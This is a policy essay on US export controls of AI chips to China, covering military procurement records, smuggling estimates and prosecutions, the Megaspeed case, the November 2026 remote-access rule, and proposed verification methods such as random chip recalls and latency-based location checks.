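If officials can't sort chips by performance, they can try to restrict sales by buyer. The United States does this through the Entity List and its rules on military users. Such rules work only if an outsider can tell military customers and uses from civilian ones, which is much easier for some technologies than for others.

### Two scales of dual use

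In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out that nearly everything an army uses has a civilian counterpart, so the label "dual-use" is little help in judging how hard a technology is to control. They propose using two scales instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production lines, and appear in different places, and on how long the owner would need to convert one into the other. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper.

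In arms control, states need closer inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability). Those inspections become dangerous when the technology is widely used across the military and the civilian economy (high integration). An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones also learns how the country makes its other drones, and perhaps some trade secrets.

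| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

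Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" because states there need inspections that are too risky to allow. They coded 24 technologies, some of them twice because the technology's character changed, for a total of 29 episodes. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The only agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification procedure.

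The same researchers graded both the technologies and the outcomes, so knowing how negotiations ended may have influenced their coding. The technologies that changed category are better evidence. In 1964, a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft and would not accept the inspections that the United States demanded. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

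Military satellites became harder to tell from civilian ones over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections because American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons ended without an agreement.

### From treaties to export controls

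The study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It excludes AI chips because it leaves out anything that can only be a component, such as a microprocessor. Vaynman and Volpe remark that most of the excluded items would count as widely used and hard to distinguish. They also predict that AI itself will fall into the dead zone. A data-centre chip would score near the bottom on distinguishability because military and civilian buyers use the same one.

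The theory concerns agreements, in which each side must consent to the limits and the checks. An export control does not need its target's consent, so only part of the reasoning applies to it.

Officials who license exports have the same difficulty as treaty inspectors in judging whether a technology will be put to military use. But a seller can make inspection a condition of sale, so the buyer must either risk exposing its secrets or go without the goods. If the buyer refuses, or if inspectors couldn't recognise military use anyway, the seller can stop selling to the whole country. Controls are therefore still possible in these cases, but the exporter has to choose between supplying nearly everyone and supplying nearly no one. The harm done by cutting off supply depends on how widely civilians use the technology. A ban on advanced chips affects hospitals, shops and universities, whereas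 a ban on uranium centrifuges hurts few civilians.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they own. That advice suits export controls poorly, because a buyer that BIS puts on the Entity List for misusing a chip still keeps the chip.

### What the Chinese military asks for

Chinese military units publish many of their contract awards and requests for bids, which gives outsiders a partial record of their purchases. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, including Nvidia and Intel. It found no public orders for high-end chips designed by Huawei or other Chinese companies.

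None of the seven vendors was on an American list, and probably none of the chips needed a licence. CSET concluded that pursuing individual vendors would be "whack-a-mole" and recommended controls based on the technical features of chips. The American government introduced such controls that October. CSET had also warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry.

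The Chinese military continued to order Nvidia chips after the U.S. imposed export controls on them. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions. Some records described servers as Chinese to disguise the American chips inside them. The study includes records of about 500 attempts by military units to get Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. One cybersecurity unit wanted A100 servers to run a password-cracking program.

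*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, describes hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware since 2023. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Another unit wanted to rent supercomputer time and required the supplier to have Nvidia's V100 or A100.

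Nobody can calculate the military's total stock from public records, because they leave out secret purchases and a request does not prove a delivery. Many of the documents also require Chinese technology. Jensen Huang argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. The records suggest that military planners also worry about relying on them, but that some units order them anyway.

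Nvidia has replied that the quantities are minuscule, since an advanced AI system uses at least a hundred thousand chips. This is a fair answer to fears that the army is secretly training a leading model, but it is less reassuring about simulations and password cracking, which need only a few servers. Small orders also make it harder to control sales by buyer. Checks would have to be nearly perfect to keep sixteen chips from a laboratory while hundreds of thousands go to businesses in the same country.

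### A management school buys two chips

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the university's management school bought two H200s from a local supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000.

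The chips may well be used to study supply chains, but they could also end up in another department, and the purchase record doesn't show which. The university's cybersecurity school had rented two servers, each with eight H200s, to adapt and train AI models.

The Entity List avoids the need to separate a university's military buyers from its civilian ones by treating the whole university as a military buyer. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer, told The Wire China, a business magazine, that even a toothbrush shipped from the United States would be "license required, license denied". Once chips are inside China, the rule still legally applies to a Chinese shop selling them, but it doesn't constrain the shop in practice. Companies in China can also lawfully sell a listed university some Nvidia products if the goods are made abroad, fall below the export-control thresholds and contain few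 controlled American parts. CSET counted at least 27 such products in 2023.

Unlisted universities are harder to judge. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the Washington research group C4ADS, reports that universities and research institutes acquired at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. It also lists a tender in which Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal. C4ADS is suspicious because the university has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state arms maker. But container terminals do use remote control, and a maritime university is a natural place to study it. Few Chinese engineering schools would count as civilian if one contract with a defence firm made a buyer military.

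Sellers can be equally hard to classify. The Wire China found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies in Nvidia's partner directory had won bids since 2022 from buyers with military ties, most of them on the Entity List. One partner, SinoInfo, posts Nvidia's letter of authorisation on its website, which includes a warning about restricted end users. The same page lists two of China's main missile makers among SinoInfo's partners. The bids did not always involve Nvidia products, and Nvidia says that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives its products.

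### The army's commercial suppliers

Chips are only part of what the Chinese military buys. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that it awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts include drones, translation software and data systems. Of the 1,560 winners, they studied the 338 that had won at least twice.

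| Supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies outside the state sector made up 72 percent of the repeat suppliers but received about a quarter of the disclosed money. The 72 percent probably overstates how civilian the suppliers are, because McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' descriptions of themselves and expect many to have hidden or informal state ties. The most successful company in the group, iFlytek Digital, has close links to a speech-recognition firm that has been on the Entity List since 2019. Another, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, was created by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design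 institute.

Most of the companies and research institutions in the study were not under American sanctions. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 14 were rated medium or low risk in an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence links, and eight were not listed. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won a contract for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. An exporter who checked the usual lists would have found no reason to refuse these buyers.

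The pattern seems deliberate. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) draw on more than 9,000 requests for bids from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the descriptions were surprisingly open about sensitive projects. They infer that the military was trying to attract commercial firms that had never worked for it.

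Companies that supply both civilian and military customers weaken any export rule based on who the buyer is. A drone company can truthfully state on an export form that it is buying chips for its civilian business, use them to develop better software, and then sell that software to the army, which never handles the chips. McFaul and Bresnick found military requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips.

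### Parts inside Russian weapons

Purchase records cover only what an army chooses to publish, but investigators in Ukraine could open up the weapons. For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research centre in London, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. At least 80 kinds were subject to American export controls, and many of the others were ordinary electronics.

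Some newer drones carry small AI computers. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets by itself, uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module made for robots and smart cameras. A hobbyist could buy the cheapest Orin kit for $249. The fastest version performs about 138 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a total processing performance of about 1,100, below the 2023 chip rule's lowest limit of 1,600, which applies to data-centre chips.

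Checking who buys a $249 module would mean tracing it through several distributors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies stopped trying to separate military from civilian buyers in Russia and barred sales of many common electronic parts to the whole country. The theory would predict this of an exporter in the dead zone. The ban was feasible because Russia was a small market for chips. The V2U appeared about three years after the ban began.

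### How far military-civil fusion works

China's military-civil fusion policy has its origins in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced the present name in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy and focused more on bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in its goals. People disagree about how much the policy has achieved.

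The growth of commercial suppliers suggests that the policy works. Two-thirds of those in the CSET study were founded after 2010. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, sold the army's Rocket Force a complete combat drone, a product that state firms had almost always supplied before. Private companies won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, almost the same share as state firms, but this is weak evidence of fair competition because the notices name only the three strongest bidders.

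State companies, however, still receive most of the money and dominate major weapons. McFaul and colleagues describe the reforms as a mixed success and cannot say whether the policy produced the new suppliers. China's technology industry was growing quickly in those years, and the army might have bought from it anyway, as most armies do.

A graduate of Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, told The Wire China that military work was "a small amount" of what his university did. He compared it with American campuses where the Pentagon pays for research and Lockheed Martin recruits students. In 2019, though, about 24 percent of Beihang's employed graduates went to defence contractors. Tyler Jost, who studies Chinese politics at Brown University, sees the Communist Party's control over universities as a large difference from the United States.

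Whether the policy or the market led a civilian firm to supply the army matters little for export controls, because American chips sold to that firm can help the army either way. The distinction matters more for firms that have no military contracts. If Beijing can order them to help, exporters have to treat every Chinese company as a possible supplier to the army. If the army mostly has to attract them with money, many will stay out, and a list of the firms that do supply it would be useful. The procurement records show firms competing for contracts, which fits better with the army having to attract suppliers, but the records would not reveal a secret order.

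### How China looks from Washington

Uncertainty about Chinese firms affects American policy even when no chips have been diverted. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), extends the idea of distinguishability from technologies to countries. A foreign government assessing a chip also considers who owns it. Kot argues that civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart the more a country requires private companies to serve the state's aims, and the more closely its civilian and military industries are tied.

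In Kot's account, Washington's policy since the 1990s was to allow civilian sales to China and refuse military ones. This became untenable as American officials lost confidence that they could tell the two apart. Xi's efforts to enlist the whole of society in national security deepened their doubts, and Washington then imposed country-wide controls in October 2022. The result is a security dilemma, in which measures one state takes to protect itself alarm another and provoke a response.

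The explanation is plausible, and it matches the reasons that American officials gave. But Kot's evidence comes from a single country, which he warns limits the conclusion. Washington also grew more hostile to China during those years for other reasons, including trade and Taiwan. It might have widened the controls even if Chinese companies had looked as independent as before. Kot himself describes the rivalry as partly a matter of misperception.

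If he is right, Beijing could weaken the case for country-wide controls by visibly separating its companies from the army. It has little reason to try, because the army benefits from its ties to those companies and American officials would doubt any separation they couldn't inspect. Using the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often does not help, since it gives outsiders less information.

### What an end-user check can verify

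BIS can inspect a buyer before granting a licence or after the goods arrive. In China it needs the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visit and sends its own officials along. In October 2022 BIS put pressure on governments that delay these checks. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on the Unverified List, which makes trade with the buyer more difficult, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. By December the ministry had allowed enough visits for BIS to remove about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

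A visit can confirm that a company exists, occupies the address on its application and has chips with the right serial numbers in its racks. It can expose a buyer with an empty office, or one that has moved its chips elsewhere, if they are still gone on the day of the visit.

Inspectors can't tell what a chip has been used for by looking at it. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and find out if some is missing, but a chip that was used to simulate a missile last month looks the same as one that was used to forecast sales. The operator's logs might help, but the operator controls them. Inspectors would otherwise have to examine the operator's programs and data, which few companies in China or elsewhere would allow. Rented computing adds another difficulty, because the customer uses the chips remotely.

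Ownership is easier to check, because exporters can search company registers for parent companies and shareholders. The suspended Affiliates Rule would have made these searches more important. But registers do not list a company's customers, so exporters cannot use them to tell whether the company works for the army.

Checks on buyers have some effect. Costello found that the controls caused friction and shortages for military buyers, who had to rely more on intermediaries and rented computing. Checks are most useful against openly military customers and large installations, where a few well-known companies take most of the chips. For small orders, the best evidence has come from the Chinese military's own notices. That evidence may not last, since the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online.

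## Can chips be kept from China once they are sold elsewhere?

An end-user check covers the company named on a licence, but many of the restricted chips in China went first to buyers in other countries. Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to data-centre companies. It also supplies server builders, such as Super Micro and Dell, and a few large distributors, which sell to smaller resellers around the world.

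It is hard to track a chip through this network, and hard to hold anyone responsible if it is diverted. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips, though they are not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. American law also applies to foreign resellers, but American officials generally need a foreign government's help to read a reseller's records or arrest its managers.

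Chips sold abroad can serve Chinese users in three ways. Smugglers can ship them to China without a licence. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can buy them for its own data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Or a Chinese company can rent them over a network from their owner. Smuggling has always been illegal. Sales to subsidiaries have needed a licence since November 2023, though some exporters came to doubt that they did. Large-scale renting was lawful until November 2026.

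### How many chips do smugglers move?

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, models two smuggling routes for 2024. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, an operating cloud company places a large order and sends part of it on to China. The researchers repeatedly drew random values for the unknowns, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The resulting estimates ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

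CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, covers smuggling up to the end of 2025. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two. Epoch estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year.

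| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, of the newsletter ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
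| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its model of the dealers from CNAS. Epoch averaged two estimates, which made its combined range narrower than the range of either one. That is sound only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and both use some of the same cases.

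Epoch's estimate of chip smuggling depends most on the detection rate. Epoch assumes that known cases represent between 10 and 80 percent of all diversion, with a median of 25 percent. Each chip in a known case therefore represents ten smuggled chips if the rate is 10 percent, but only 1.25 if it is 80 percent. Epoch bases these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught as often as tax evaders.

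Two cases, those of Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total. If the allegations against Megaspeed are wrong, the total falls by about two-fifths. Epoch allows for this by using a range that starts at zero for the number of chips Megaspeed diverted.

Trade statistics are also consistent with smuggling through Malaysia worth more than $3 billion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese importers have little reason to hide these purchases, because selling the chips is legal in China. Two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently, but a sixfold difference is large.

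### The largest prosecutions

In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the defendants arranged the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that had no room to house or use so many. They say they have traced servers worth $510 million that went to China in April and May 2025. At the average price in Epoch's figures, that is about 16,000 chips.

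The defendants allegedly prepared for an inspection by filling a site with dummy servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only checked serial numbers against a list would have found nothing wrong.

Other cases are much smaller. Singapore charged three people with fraud in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. A plea agreement in the case of Hao Global, an American firm, covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. Another American case, against ALX Solutions, involves about 1,600. Courts have thus established only a small fraction of the amount in any of the estimates, which rest mainly on allegations and press reports.

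Smuggling pays well. CNAS calculated that three deals described in the press probably earned the smugglers about $140 million. At the time, BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

### A year of doubt about subsidiaries

A Chinese company can get chips without smuggling if its subsidiary in another country can buy them. BIS closed this route in November 2023 by requiring a licence for any sale of advanced chips to a company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips were going.

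The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new section that required licences worldwide. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, exporters had reason to ask whether the older requirement still applied. The diffusion rule remained in the regulations because BIS had not yet published a regulation rescinding it.

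The Government Accountability Office (GAO) added to the confusion on 12 May 2026 by deciding that the announcement itself counted as a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything, so the decision changed little in practice.

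The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries had applied all along because it was older than the diffusion rule. But BIS let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice. It did not define "bona fide", so an operator with doubtful purchases from the previous year could not tell whether it qualified.

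The guidance applies to chips going to any country except the United States. A Chinese company's American subsidiary can therefore buy chips for use in America without an export taking place. In November 2026, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to address such subsidiaries.

### Why renting was legal

Renting out chips remotely was legal because BIS did not consider it an export. The agency advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was a service outside its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully rent chips to a Chinese laboratory, even though shipping them to the laboratory required a licence.

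For training a model, rented chips are nearly as useful as owned ones. The customer sends data and programs, runs the training and downloads the finished weights. Renting is less suitable for a military unit, because it may not want to send secret work abroad and the chips' owner can end the contract. But a company that trains commercial models has less to hide, and the military can adapt those models later.

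### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to tell renting from smuggling. The company, founded in 2023, buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Epoch quotes press reports that it had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or on their way to a site. Johnson repeats later reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies.

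BIS opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore with local police, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. House Democrats have since asked for records on whether Commerce halted its inquiry or transferred it to the Justice Department. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

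The case drew wide attention in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over a relationship with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. The board reinstated him within two weeks. Meanwhile, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Treasury secretary revealed that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List but the Commerce Department had not.

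On 23 November the Commerce Department gave way and added Megaspeed to its Entity List, as Revell reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). It also added six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, some of them Megaspeed affiliates. Licence applications to supply any of the seven with items covered by American export rules now face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

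BIS can list a company on suspicion, which lets it act sooner than a prosecutor could. But it listed Megaspeed 17 months after the visit, and the listing does not recover chips that the company already has or may have sent on.

### The November 2026 rule

A week before the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Commerce said publicly that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that it would affect China much more than listing a single company would.

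BIS still does not treat renting itself as an export, but the rule restricts the chips used for it. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. An operator that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence for the change of use, even if someone else imported the chips. Officials will decide applications case by case.

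Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The threat should work on an operator that plans to buy more American chips, but it will matter less to one that has all the chips it needs.

The second part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. BIS says these countries pose an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add others. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

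There are two main exemptions. Companies with an American headquarters or parent can bring chips into the five countries without this licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The limit on remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems (programs that choose products for shoppers or videos for viewers), which BIS considers less dangerous.

The exemption for recommender systems spares a large civilian business, but it brings back the difficulty of telling uses apart. These systems run on the same chips as language models, and a company like ByteDance develops both. The operator has to find out which of them its customer is running and whether that changes after the contract begins.

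The limit also hinders only some uses. It should obstruct the training of leading models, but 700 H100s would be ample for the simulations and password cracking that Chinese military units have sought chips for. Each unlinked data centre has its own allowance, and no operator can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster also call some of BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", because BIS now takes a position on whether arrangements that operators made before the rule existed were legal. BIS put the rule into force before taking public comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, notes that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers face more safeguards. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

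The policy may change again. On 20 November President Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", and promised "tremendous penalties". He gave no details and had not briefed his officials. The rule that took effect the day before allows such data centres under licence.

### What inspectors could check

The limits and licences all depend on someone being able to find out where a chip is and who uses it. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves provide no way to do this.

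More investigators would help, because they can notice when a small company orders more servers than it could house, and they cost honest buyers nothing. CNAS asked Congress in 2025 to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House had requested, and it expects fines to cover the expense. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked for $450 million. Paying whistleblowers may be the best way to catch a scheme whose paperwork is in order. CNAS recommends this too, because a similar programme for financial fraud has helped to collect at least $7 billion since 2011.

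Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would be enough. They propose that exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the checking, and they choose methods that could be in use within about a year. The table shows their effectiveness rating for each check, along with its main limits and costs.

| Check | Rating | What it can miss | Cost to an honest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents | Low | Forged papers and later resales | Paperwork |
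| Checking a customer's owners and business before the sale | Medium | Anything that happens afterwards | Disclosure of ownership |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Dummy equipment, chips moved after the visit | Staff time and access for outsiders |
| Live video of the data centre | Medium | Staged or AI-generated images | Cameras or a guided tour |
| Recalling random chips | High | Small diversions | A few chips out of service |
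| Measuring a chip's response time | High | Chips in transit or switched off | Very little |
| Auditing the capacity that cloud companies rent out | Medium | The purpose of the work | Disclosure of customers' usage |

An auditor can use documents to trace a chip from the invoice to the warehouse and confirm that an American company did not sell it directly to a barred customer. Avellar and Grunewald expect these checks to stop only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, because more sophisticated ones can forge the documents or hide behind other companies.

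A visit is more convincing if inspectors switch the machines on. Doing so would have exposed the alleged dummies in the Super Micro case. But inspectors also need to know how many chips should be there. BIS has records of what exporters have shipped, but most owners don't have to report how many chips they currently hold. CNAS proposed that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes owners abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald want a central registry.

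### Recalling chips at random

With a registry, BIS could name a chip by serial number and require its owner to send it to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sent the chip to China could hardly get it back in time.

The method would work well against large diversions. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had gone to China, the chance that ten randomly chosen chips would all be among the 86,000 still present would be (86 ÷ 136)¹⁰, or about 1 percent. If only 1 percent of the chips were missing, though, ten requests would find none of them missing 90 percent of the time, and BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 percent chance of catching the owner. That 1 percent would be 1,360 chips, far more than the sixteen that one Chinese military laboratory asked for.

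Honest owners would lose little. Avellar and Grunewald cite an American computing centre that replaced about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s a year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 136,000 chips would already replace about 600 a year, twice as many as BIS would recall in the second example. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise fake chips, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

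### Chips that prove where they are

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that lets each one prove its identity. A trusted server at a known location can send the chip a challenge and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds, there and back, proves the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply would rule out China, whose nearest province is almost 2,000 kilometres away. For chips close to the Chinese border, the server must be much nearer.

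A chip's slow reply to a trusted server doesn't prove that the chip is in China, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. A fast reply can clear an honest owner, but an inspector would have to follow up on a slow one. An attacker who controls one of the trusted servers could also falsify the measurements. Chips in a warehouse can't reply, so smuggling could go unnoticed for some time.

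Location checks would cost chipmakers little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, now part of the defence bill, would require some form of location check. Honest buyers might fear that Washington could use the connection to switch their chips off, though a chip can report its location without having a remote off switch.

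Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company used it all day.

For rented chips, the best evidence is in cloud companies' billing records, which already list the chip type, hours and customer. Ansari thinks this kind of monitoring is possible today. An auditor could use the records to check whether an operator has exceeded 12 million TPP, but only if the auditor knows who the customers really are. Customers would have to accept that outsiders can see how much computing they buy.

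Learning what a customer does with the chips is harder. Researchers have trained programs to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who try to disguise their work. The programs also only distinguish AI training from other kinds of computing, while an operator applying the November rule has to tell a recommender system from a language model.

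A tamper-resistant meter on the chip could count its operations without relying on the operator's records. Ansari cites estimates that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to get it into enough data centres. Even then, the meter would not show whether any of those operations were for an army.

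## Can AI models and software be controlled?

Unlike a chip, a trained model is a file that can be copied without giving up the original. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Stored at 8 bits each, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An office with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in about six hours, and every recipient could pass on identical copies.

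Running the copy still takes hardware. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3 at that precision takes at least 20 of them. Chip controls can therefore still partly limit who runs the largest models after publication, but not who runs small ones that fit on a gaming card.

American export regulations also exclude software and technical information that the owner has made freely available to the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exclusion to the constitutional protection of free speech. BIS therefore cannot control a model's weights once a company has posted them for anyone to download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, a free model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company could not take back copies that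 had already been downloaded.

Officials cannot separate military models from civilian ones. A bank can use a general model to find security flaws in its software so it can fix them, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service can use the same model to find the same flaws.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) doubted that controls on algorithms could work, because anyone with an internet-connected device can export them. They cited the precedent of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

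The US government classified strong encryption as a munition to keep adversaries from gaining communications that American intelligence could not read. Software companies could generally export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the number an eavesdropper has to try. The limit was a performance threshold and, like the thresholds for computers, it became outdated. In January 1997, a Berkeley graduate student used a network of university workstations to break a 40-bit message in three and a half hours.

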